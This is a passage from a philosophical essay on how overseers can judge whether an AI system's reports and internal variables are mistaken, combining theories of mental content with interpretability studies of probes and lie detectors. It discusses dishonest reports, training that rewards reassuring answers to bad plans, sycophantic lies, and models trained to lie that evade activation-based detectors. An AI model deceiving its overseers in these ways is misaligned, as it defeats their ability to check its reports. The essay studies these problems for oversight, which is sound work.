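where S ranges over people and C (here a set of conditions, not the condition in the pipes) describes good circumstances for judging. If the equation meets the following requirements, people's judgements in those circumstances determine which things the concept applies to:

- The circumstances must be *substantial*. "Whatever it takes to get the answer right" does not count.
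- Their description must not presuppose that there is already a fact, independent of the judgements, about what the concept applies to.
- The equation must be knowable *a priori*, by understanding the concept and without investigating the world.

Wright thinks we can describe good conditions for judging that something is red, such as a plain view and an attentive observer, without assuming facts about which things are red. We can't do the same for shape. An observer has to look at a solid object from several sides to judge its shape, which takes time, so the conditions must include that the object keeps its shape meanwhile. This assumes that the object has a shape regardless of what she thinks.

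The engineers' strict rule easily meets the requirements. The only circumstance it specifies is that someone asks the system about the plan, and the equation is knowable a priori because the engineers stipulated it. If "K" instead refers to condition C in the pipes, the equation fails the last requirement. It is no longer knowable a priori, because only an investigation could show that the system says "yes" to exactly the plans that involve C.

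An engineer who likes the strict rule but worries about deception might add that the reports settle what K is *provided that the system answers honestly*. Wright faces a similar problem with intentions. People are authorities on what they intend unless they deceive themselves, but the condition that they not deceive themselves amounts to "whatever it takes to be right". He settles for the weaker claim that we may presume a person's view of her own intentions to be correct until there is evidence against it. The engineer's proviso has the same fault. An honest report about K is one that matches what the system registers about K, so there must already be something for it to match. If the engineer can make sense of a dishonest report about K, she has stopped treating the reports as what makes a plan involve K.

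The philosopher Mark Johnston raises two objections to Wright that are relevant to the engineers. The first is that a belief can't determine what a concept applies to unless the belief already has some content. Likewise, the system's "yes" to "Does this plan involve K?" has no definite content until "K" does. The strict rule can avoid this circularity if "yes" counts as a mere output, like the sound of a bell, but then "yes" is not a report about K.

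Johnston's second objection to Wright's treatment of colour concerns explanation. "John believes the apple is red because it is red" explains John's belief, but "John believes it is red because he is attentive, has a plain view and believes it is red" does not. The engineers can use this objection to test what they mean. If they want to be able to say that the system answered "yes" *because* the plan involved K, the answer can't be what makes the plan involve K.

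In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright grants that truth and error need some gap between the correct use of a word and what people are inclined to say, but he doubts that the gap must be as wide as realists suppose. He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, in which a person's character depends on how she tends to behave, yet she can act out of character. K could depend on the reports in the same way. Here again, a report that departed from the usual pattern would be false, but a consistent pattern could not be faulted.

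### The loose cable

Step 2 of the argument assumed that tracking is perfect covariation, a match in every case. Philosophers have proposed several other relations to explain how thoughts can be about things. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) describes their question as what determines the content of a mental representation, and he says there is no agreed answer. Most of their theories concern inner states whose meaning does not come from convention, so they suit the variable v better than the word "yes". The variable v can therefore serve as the example, but the same difficulty arises for reports.

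Suppose v was high for fifty of the plans in the spring recordings. For forty-five, C was present in the works and caused the rise. For the other five, C was absent, but a loose cable on the turbidity meter sent the system false readings just like those C produces. The engineers see only the values of v, which are high in all fifty cases.

v may have been wrong about five plans, or it may have been right about all fifty because it tracks "C or a loose cable". Deciding between these is an instance of Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. A theory of content has to explain why a state means one thing rather than "that thing or whatever else sets it off".

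On the simplest theory, a state represents cats if and only if a cat causes every occurrence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox caused her belief, the theory implies that the belief was about "a cat or a small fox" all along, so it was true. Any apparent mistake becomes a correct judgement about a wider subject in the same way. If tracking means perfect covariation, then v tracks "C or a loose cable" and made no mistakes. The no-error argument then applies to the internal variable as well as to the report.

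Some false triggers are not errors. If someone asks what kind of animal is called Fido, you think of a dog, though no dog caused the thought and you have made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warns that it may be too quick to treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as the same problem. Similarly, v might rise because an engineer has pasted a report on the March failures into the system's instructions. A good theory should count this as neither a sighting of C nor a false alarm.

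### Normal conditions

Tree rings indicate a tree's age if the weather has been normal. Dennis Stampe and later Fred Dretske used conditions of this kind to separate the causes that give a state its content from the rest. In a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a state R *indicates* that C obtains if C does obtain and, given certain background conditions,

$$\Pr(C \mid R) = 1.$$

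Over all fifty plans, the probability of C given a high v is only 45/50, or 0.9. If the background conditions include sound cables, they exclude the five bad cases and the probability is 1. So v indicates C for the other forty-five plans.

Indication alone still leaves no room for error, because a state cannot indicate something that isn't so. On the five bad occasions, v doesn't indicate C at all, so it can't be indicating C falsely. Dretske therefore proposes that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. Things sometimes fail to perform their functions, and a high v when C is absent could be such a failure.

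He also saw a difficulty in deciding when an indicator is wrong, because the answer depends on what it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and so down to sediment free of the oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet held above them can draw them upward to their deaths. In that case the magnets are wrong if their function is to indicate safe water, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The loose cable raises the same doubt, because v may have been wrong about the pipes or right about the readings that reached it.

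Dretske replied that a state represents the distant condition if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it. If the works installed a new kind of meter, and v came to respond to C through that meter too, no fixed list of readings would be a good candidate for what v represents. The reply is controversial, and it doesn't settle what a state represents in a system that never learns a new way to detect the condition.

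The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes another objection from Fodor to defining meaning by normal conditions. Suppose a state means "dog" in good light. Why should it still mean "dog" in bad light, when foxes also trigger it, rather than "dog or fox"? A philosopher who wants to explain meaning from scratch cannot answer that someone intended it to, but an overseer can. She can stipulate that "K" refers to whatever raises v while the meters are working properly, and that it keeps this referent when they are not, just as "one metre" keeps its referent when Kripke's stick expands.

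Intentions help less with the learning version of the theory, which Dretske also proposed. In this version, a teacher makes sure during training that only dogs set off the pupil's "dog" state, and a fox that sets it off afterwards causes an error. Fodor replies that a fox shown just before training ended would also have set it off, so the pupil may have learned "dog or fox". The trainers of an AI system can answer that they meant "diamond", just as the teacher meant "dog". But no one who trained the system at the water works meant v to track C, because none of them had the concept of C.

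### Dependence between causes

Fodor's own solution does without normal conditions. He observes that foxes cause dog-thoughts only because people mistake them for dogs, whereas dogs would cause dog-thoughts even if nobody ever made that mistake. He calls this *asymmetric dependence*. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state "X" means X if

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
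2. for anything else, Y, that causes "X"s, its power to do so depends on the power of Xs to do so, but not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a time and is not merely a matter of which connection came first.

The third clause excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation does not mean food.

The loose cable seems to fit. It raises v only because its false readings resemble the ones C produces. If C could not raise v, the cable couldn't either, but the system could learn to ignore the faulty meter and still respond to C. On this account, v is about C, and the five bad cases are errors.

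The result changes if we compare C with the readings. C raises v only through those readings, so if they lost their power to raise v, C would lose its power too. But if C stopped producing such readings, they would still raise v whenever they occurred. So C's power depends on theirs, and v is about the readings. The cable produced such readings, so there was no error. Adding more meters doesn't make v about C, because each reading may then have its own link to v, and no single link supports all the others.

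Adams and Aizawa point out another problematic kind of cause. Electrodes in the brain could produce a dog-state whether or not dogs could. This is far-fetched for people but easy in AI systems, where anyone with access to the activations can set v to a high value directly. Their ability to do this doesn't depend on C, so clause 2 fails and v means nothing.

### What training kept

A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. On the *etiological* theory, it has that function because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood. Theories that base content on such functions allow for error, because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. These theories differ on what function a given state has.

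Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the organism uses the state. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The slap is about danger because diving saved beavers' lives only when danger was present. Most slaps could be false alarms, since an unnecessary dive does little harm. Dretske's theory requires normal conditions to guarantee a match, but Millikan's requires only enough matches for the users of the signal to have benefited. On her theory, if training preserved v because the planning part of the system did better by responding to it when C was present, then v is about C. The five bad cases could then be errors, and so could forty-five out of fifty.

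In Karen Neander's account, a sensory state represents C if evolution selected the sensory system for producing that state in response to C. If evolution also selected the sensory system for responding to something nearer, such as light reflected from C, that must have been a means of responding to C, and not the reverse. By the same reasoning, v is about C rather than the readings if training taught the AI system to respond to certain readings as a way of responding to C.

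Neander's and Millikan's theories can assign different meanings to the same brain state. Paul Pietroski imagines animals called kimu, one of which has a mutation that gives it a brain state triggered by red things. Kimu with this state enjoy it, and climb a hill each morning to see something red. Their predators, the snorf, stay in the valley, so the climbers survive. On Neander's theory the state means that something is red, but on Millikan's it means that there are no snorf in that direction, even if the kimu has never seen one.

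An engineer who asks about K would face the same choice. Suppose v responds to a slow pulse in the water pressure, and training preserved v because such pulses often precede bad water. On Neander's theory, K would be the pulse, so a harmless pulse would still be K. On Millikan's theory, K would be something more like a danger to the water, so v would be wrong about a harmless pulse. Both theories allow error, but they disagree about which reports are errors.

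Shea's theory fits trained systems well because feedback during learning can supply the relevant functions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a representational system produces some outcome robustly, meaning across various inputs and conditions. Selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has stabilised that outcome, or a designer intended it. The system produces it because its internal parts stand in usable relations, such as correlations, to features of the environment. A part that helped produce success by correlating with a feature can therefore fail to match that feature. Shea's book sets aside beliefs and conscious states, which is another reason to apply his theory to v before applying it to anything the system says.

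All these theories make content depend on the past, which Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes is controversial in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*. An overseer may welcome this dependence, because the system cannot change its past. But Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths have both defended a "modern history" account, in which function depends on recent selection. On this account, a penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' wings were. If recent training counts in the same way, an update in June can change v's function and so what K is, unless the engineers tied the word to the function v had in March.

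A second difficulty comes from what training rewards. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program called SmartCredit that rejects a mortgage application from a woman named Lucie because it scored her at 550. Its makers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. The bank tells Lucie that 550 represents her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes the number mean that.

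One could answer that 550 represents the score an assessor would have given Lucie. If the assessors were too harsh on people like her, 550 could be correct as a report of their score but wrong as a measure of her creditworthiness. An etiological theory seems to favour reading it as a report of their score, since SmartCredit's makers adjusted the system whenever it departed from the assessors' scores, even if those scores were wrong. Reports about K would raise the same problem if trainers rewarded answers that the engineers found convincing. The function of a "no" might then be to match what the engineers will accept. On such a theory, a "no" that reassured them about a bad plan would be performing its function and might not count as an error.

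### Whose knowledge?

Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of content are too closely modelled on human beings, and that anyone adapting them to AI needs a way to choose between adaptations. They suggest choosing the one that maximizes the knowledge of whoever is interpreting the system, and call this "interpreter-centric knowledge-maximization". It is easy to confuse with a principle that favours whichever interpretation gives the *system* the most knowledge, which could lead to a different result at the water works.

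If we try to maximise the system's knowledge, "C or a loose cable" looks like a good interpretation of v. If v responds dependably to both, the system could know something about all fifty plans on this interpretation, but about at most forty-five if v is about C. One could reply that knowing that C is present is worth more than knowing that either C is present or a cable is loose. Even so, the principle tends to excuse the system, which is strange for a principle meant for overseers.

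The engineers' own knowledge is a reason to favor the other interpretation. If v is about the disjunction, it would never mislead them, but it would tell them little, since they would not know whether to stop the plan or tighten a cable. If v is about C, they learn something useful forty-five times and are misled five times. Which interpretation gives them more knowledge depends on how much a useful truth should count and on whether they can know something from a source that is right nine times in ten. Either version of the principle can allow errors, because it chooses an interpretation for the whole pattern of outputs and need not make each one true.

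### What the overseer would have to know

| What tracking consists in | Are the five high readings errors? | What the overseer must know to say so |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect covariation | No | No further fact would help |
| Indication under normal conditions | Yes, if v has the function of indicating C | Which conditions are normal for v, and what its function is |
| Asymmetric dependence | Yes, unless v is about the readings | Which causal links would survive if others broke |
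| Function | Yes, if training preserved v because of C | Why training preserved v |
| Maximising knowledge | It depends on whose knowledge counts and how one measures it | What each interpretation would let them know |

An overseer who wants to say that a report or a variable was wrong always needs some fact beyond the match between outputs and circumstances. She could ask the system for that fact, such as whether conditions are normal or why training preserved v, but the answer would be another report, and she would have to trust it to judge the first.

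She can get some of what she needs elsewhere. An engineer can check a cable by hand without any idea of what C is. She can then distrust high values of v from days when the meter was faulty, even though she can't say what v should have tracked on those days. But she can't show by inspecting meters that her list of normal conditions is complete. If something unknown also raises v while every meter is working, "whatever raises v in normal conditions" will cover that as well as C.

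She can also learn something about the history of training if the developers kept the data and a record of what they rewarded, neither of which depends on the system's current output. These records could show that training rewarded, for instance, accurate predictions of turbidity or the approval of human raters, but not which condition in the pipes made v useful for earning those rewards. To test for asymmetric dependence, she could feed altered readings to a copy of the system and see how v responds. This would reveal the links from the readings to v, but testing the link from C to the readings would require producing or removing C, which she doesn't know how to do.

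The engineers could also assign v a function themselves. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. The engineers could declare that v's function is to detect the condition that caused the failures on the 3rd and the 9th of March. A high v would then be wrong whenever that condition was absent, but the March failures would now largely determine what K is. If those failures had different causes, v can't perform the assigned function.

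The overseer may still not notice an error. Wright describes a basic form of realism on which a statement's truth depends only on its meaning and the state of the world, whatever anyone judges. If "K" refers to C, a "no" about K can be false in that sense even if nobody ever finds out. But the engineers can now treat a conflict between v and the report as evidence. When v is high and the report is "no", and both are about C, at least one of them is wrong, so the engineers have a reason to investigate both.

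## What does an internal variable track?

A conflict between v and the system's answer is evidence about K only if v is about one particular condition. The engineers assumed it was when they coined the word, but a trained network doesn't come with a list that matches its variables to things in the world. Someone has to work out the matches, and logic alone allows many different ones.

### Many mappings, the same truths

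Training a reporter for the SmartVault is like searching for any mapping from the owner's words to parts of the predictor's network that makes the teachers' answers true. The intended mapping pairs "diamond" with the part of the network that represents diamonds. A scrambled mapping might pair "diamond" with the part that represents eggs and reassign other words to compensate. If both mappings make the same answers true, a training method that uses only the truth of the answers cannot select the intended one.

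Hilary Putnam's *permutation argument* shows how to build a scrambled mapping. Suppose the engineers have three tanks called Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash leaks, the other two don't, and Ash drains into Birch. Now move every name on by one tank and adjust the other words to match:

| Expression | Intended mapping | Scrambled mapping |
|---|---|---|
| "Ash" | tank 1 | tank 2 |
| "Birch" | tank 2 | tank 3 |
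| "Cedar" | tank 3 | tank 1 |
| "leaks" | applies to tank 1 | applies to tank 2 |
| "drains into" | holds from tank 1 to tank 2 | holds from tank 2 to tank 3 |

"Ash leaks" is true on both mappings, because on each "leaks" applies to whichever tank is named "Ash". "Birch leaks" is false on both. "A leaking tank drains into one that doesn't leak" is true on both, though it names no tank.

The recipe works for any number of objects. Let I be the intended mapping, and let π be any rearrangement of the objects that never sends two of them to the same place. For every name n and predicate P, define a new mapping I′ by

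$$I'(n) = \pi(I(n)), \qquad I'(P) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(P)\},$$

and treat relations in the same way, pair by pair. Every sentence built from these words then has the same truth value under I′ as under I, so adding more sentences cannot expose the scramble.

One could object that "leaks" cannot apply to tank 2, which is dry, because people learned the word around leaking things and this causal history ties it to leaks. Putnam replied that a theory of causal ties is just more sentences, in which a permutation can reinterpret "cause" as easily as "leaks". David Lewis and other critics answered that the world itself, through causation or some other constraint, limits what words refer to, whatever sentences anybody accepts. They were not proposing to add a sentence about causation.

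The critics seem right about human language. Putnam's conclusion assumes that only the truth values of whole sentences determine what the words in them refer to, but a speaker can also help determine this by pointing, for example at a wet floor. The assumption does fit a reporter whose only feedback is whether its answers agree with a teacher's.

Exact scrambles should be rare even there. Few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure, so a mapping that confuses diamonds with eggs will probably fail as more questions are asked. But a question doesn't help if its answer follows logically from the training answers, because every mapping that makes those answers true also makes the new one true. And if the teachers made mistakes, a mapping that makes their mistakes true fits the training data better than the intended one does.

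To find the intended mapping, a researcher therefore has to examine what activates a part of the network, what that part affects, and perhaps when in training it first appeared. The engineers have an easier task because they start with a part, v, that already has causal ties to the pipes, so no permutation can make it about the moon. But they know those ties only from a limited set of recordings, and several conditions may fit the recordings equally well.

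### A board that nobody showed the network

Researchers can study this problem in a network trained on a subject they fully understand. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to her own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on sequences of legal moves. It learned to predict legal moves accurately, although its training data included no description of the board.

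To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used *probes*, which are small separate models that learn to read some property off a network's activations. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, so if it succeeds, the property corresponds to a direction, as v does. Non-linear probes are more flexible, and they did much better than linear ones at classifying each square as black, white or empty.

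Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suspected that the labels were at fault. They trained linear probes to say whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best results from any layer of the network were:

| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
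| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time, so the first probe had learned little. The network's directions track whose disc it is. "Mine" means black at odd moves and white at even moves.

If an overseer had recorded the network only at odd moves, "black" would have fitted the "mine" direction perfectly, and she would have had no reason to doubt it until she looked at an even move. The engineers may be in the same position with their spring recordings. Even a description that matches v in every recording could, like "black", match only because of when they recorded.

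There are independent reasons to prefer "mine". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found network components that draw information only from one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions in the sequence.

They then tested whether the network used these directions. For 1,000 partial games, they pushed the activations along the direction for "mine" or "yours" at one square to flip the disc there. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it.

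This is good evidence that the network uses its record of the board, but it doesn't favour "mine" over "black". Li and colleagues' method, which edits the activations using the non-linear black/white probe, gave 0.12 errors. At any given move, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from mine to yours or from yours to mine, so both edits should produce the same behaviour. The rules of the game, the way the components work and the simplicity of the probe do favour "mine".

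Othello contains a real permutation. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the opening position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The pattern of legal moves therefore cannot settle whether a direction concerns square a4 or the opposite square, h5. The labels settle it, because people give the network the label "A4" when somebody plays on a4. This supports Putnam's critics, since a causal link from the square to the network determines which square the direction concerns when the pattern of truths cannot.

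The network's use of its internal board also changes during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the midpoint, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one from which the whole board can be read. They suspect that it has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method at once. The importance of a variable like v could likewise vary from plan to plan, with almost no effect on some.

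The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

All these researchers knew the rules of Othello and could reconstruct the board after every move, whereas nobody at the water works can label any plan as involving C. Nanda and colleagues did find a direction they had not expected, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped, but they already had the concept of a flipped disc and could label examples of it.

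### Searching for truth without labels

If a network had a variable for *truth*, overseers could use it to check statements whose truth they did not know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find one without labels. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and the researchers reasoned that few other features of a language model are likely to follow this rule. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a direction in the model's activations that follows it.

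The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these x⁺ and x⁻. The network processes both, and a normalisation step removes the obvious difference that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe p then assigns each text a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to minimise

$$\left[p(x^+) - \bigl(1 - p(x^-)\bigr)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

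summed over all the pairs. The left-hand term is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this condition has almost nothing to do with truth. Take any yes/no property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Suppose a probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The left-hand term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The other term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score, although in this example it only tracks whether the question has an even number of letters.

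They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that any probe can be changed to give any pattern of yes/no answers without changing its score. Even a probe that did separate true from false would not show which side was which. This is the permutation problem with two objects, "true" and "false". Burns and colleagues settled it by comparing the probe's answers with known ones and reversing them if fewer than half were right, so their method still needed labels at the last step.

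The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments on several models, including Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values, instead predicted the added word perfectly.

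Nobody would find "Banana" and "Shed" in ordinary data, so the researchers tried something more realistic. They told the model that Alice is an expert on film reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion of hers to each prompt. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, but almost half the CCS runs still produced probes that predicted what she would say about texts on companies. In a model trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had a similarly clear effect on the probes only when the prompt repeated it several times.

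Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Relatedly, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the normalisation step removes the most prominent difference within each pair, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

Training a probe on labelled statements does not guarantee that it tracks truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", with high accuracy. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the same approach on statements containing "not". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recounts that accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The paper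 adds that many properties coincide with truth on any usable set of examples, such as being true *and* easy to verify online. Removing every such property from a dataset is much harder than adding negations.

### What newer probes have changed

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the trouble with negation depends on the layer. It trained probes on simple affirmative statements at each layer of a network and scored how well they ranked true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is the wrong way round. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on statements like those they had trained on. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, but this reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

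A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5, because the early probes must be following something very reliably. They behave as if they track whether the statement would be true with its "not" removed, which for affirmative statements is the same as whether the statement is true. Someone who found one of these directions using only affirmative statements and called it "truth" would not have realized that the label could refer to either property. A direction from a few layers later would have been a better choice.

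More capable models seem to have fewer of these problems. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth generalized to new logical forms on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where even simple probes worked on negated statements. The failure Levinstein and Herrmann found is therefore not inherent to language models.

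Other results are less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on another, and took this as evidence against a single, universal truth signal. It used three fairly small models, so model size might explain the difference. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters too.

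In the larger of those two models, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, or lies told in settings that reverse the usual expectations about honesty. Probes trained on all the types together worked well on all of them. A network can contain several directions that track truth over different ranges of cases, and a probe's success on some cases doesn't show how far beyond them it works. The training that turns a raw language model into a chat model also moved the direction for sycophantic lying away from the others, so updating a model may change which cases a direction covers.

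The most demanding test is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. On 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, all four lie detectors improved as the models became more capable. On the specially trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney attributes part of that to having selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. Plausibly, the other detectors did worse because the probes had learned to recognise signs of being told to lie, which usually accompany lying, rather than lying itself. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

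These studies all looked for truth or lying, which people already understood and could label in at least some cases. Successful probes often turned out to track something close to their intended subject instead of the subject itself, and new kinds of example can reveal this. The engineers could look for such examples too, but they wouldn't know which kinds to try.

### Standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal variable should be called a "belief". They propose four requirements, each of which a variable can meet to varying degrees.

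*Accuracy* requires the variable to be mostly right about matters where people know the answers and the model should have true beliefs. It assumes that true beliefs help explain why the model performs well. Testing v directly for accuracy would require a list of plans labelled by whether they involve C, which nobody has.

*Coherence* requires consistency across negations, rephrasings and combinations of statements. If a model believes "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also believe the two joined by "and". Overseers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should be confident that it is one or the other. The CCS experiments show that coherence alone is too weak a requirement, since many features meet it.

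*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the location of cities to the size of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently in different subjects, but people could then hardly use the decoding method in subjects where they don't already know the answers. For v, uniformity would mean that a high value indicates the same thing in winter as in summer, and in plans about pumps as in plans about chemicals.

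*Use* requires that the model rely on the variable when it produces its output, as a believer relies on her beliefs. Interventions can test this, but Herrmann and Levinstein warn that the test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher edits a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But researchers do not know enough about a model's overall workings to predict what an edited belief should do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things based on them.

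Suppose the engineers found a direction that met all four requirements. They could use it to learn which sentences the system treats as true, but they would still need a sentence about C. Testing "Tuesday's plan involves K" could show them that the system accepts the sentence, but not what the sentence is about, because that depends on how the system uses "K". It would be better to test thousands of ordinary sentences, such as "There is air in the eastern main", and see which ones the system treats as true exactly when v is high. This could identify C if the engineers' vocabulary can describe it and they just haven't thought of the description. If no combination of their words describes C, they would get a list of things that tend to occur with it.

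### A log with a blank in it

The philosopher David Chalmers has a broader aim. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people need to know an AI system's *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or degree of confidence toward propositions such as "It is hot outside". It isn't enough to know which concepts are active. The concepts of killing and of people would both be active in a system that represents an order to kill people, but also in one that represents an order not to. And a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, or have one as its goal. (Chalmers allows a broad sense of "attitude" in which even a thermostat has a goal, so his programme doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.)

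The engineers have been treating a high v as something like a belief that C is present. But v would also be high before many failures if it represented C as something to bring about, or if it became active whenever the system considered C, including when it ruled C out. In all three cases v would be about C, but the engineers would need to respond very differently in each.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A second system would take the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the network's attitudes over time. An entry for a chess program might record a goal of winning and a judgement, with confidence 0.8, that a certain queen move will achieve it. An entry for the water works might record a judgement, with confidence 0.9, that today's plan involves "____". Chalmers says the log should allow for propositions that neither our language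 nor the system's can express, and people may need new notation for them. "K" could be such notation, but someone still has to determine what it stands for.

Chalmers bases his hope that this is possible on theories of mental content, most of which appeal to information, use or both. Information concerns the earlier conditions a state correlates with, and use concerns the state's role in later processing and behaviour. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so he notes that theorists increasingly combine the two. To say what v refers to in this way, the engineers would need to know both what raises v across a wide range of circumstances and what the system does differently when v is high.

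Current methods supply only parts of this. Probes depend mainly on information, and someone must already know the facts to train them. That is possible for Othello and other artificial worlds, but Chalmers considers it much harder in realistic cases. Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find variables that nobody specified. These networks re-encode activations as a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges could activate it too. A variable like v would be among the units that nobody could interpret, so the method would help people find it but not learn what it was about.

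### How far interventions narrow the candidates

The engineers can experiment on a copy of the system. Suppose they raise v artificially while the copy plans an ordinary day, and the copy delays the filter cleaning and increases the chlorine. This would show that v affects the planning. It would also count against candidates that give no reason for more chlorine, such as the time of day. And it would be some evidence that v is more like a belief that C is present than a goal of producing C, since the copy seems to be trying to counteract something.

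The copy would behave the same way whether v represented C, the meter readings that C usually produces, or a general danger to the water that C is one way of causing. As with "black" and "mine" in Othello, an edit cannot show which description is right if they all predict the same behaviour. The engineers need circumstances in which the descriptions predict different behaviour, and they can arrange those on purpose only if they have thought of both descriptions. They can compare C with the readings because they know about the meters. If the alternatives are C and some other condition for which they also lack a concept, they can only vary the copy's inputs widely and look for changes in v that their current description does not predict.

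An edit may also change less than it seems to. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Similarly, raising v might change the chlorine dose but not the system's forecast of water quality. In that case, the engineers may have altered only one of several variables that together represent C, or v may represent something narrower than C.

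Experiments on the network also cannot settle what v is about. Suppose a bacterial film causes the readings that raise v at one water works, while a mineral deposit causes exactly the same readings at another that runs an identical copy of the system. Every edit and every probe would give the same results at both. Yet on the most popular theories of content, v is about the film at the first works and the deposit at the second. Similarly, in Putnam's example, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth but would refer to a different liquid on a planet whose lakes contained one that only looked the same.

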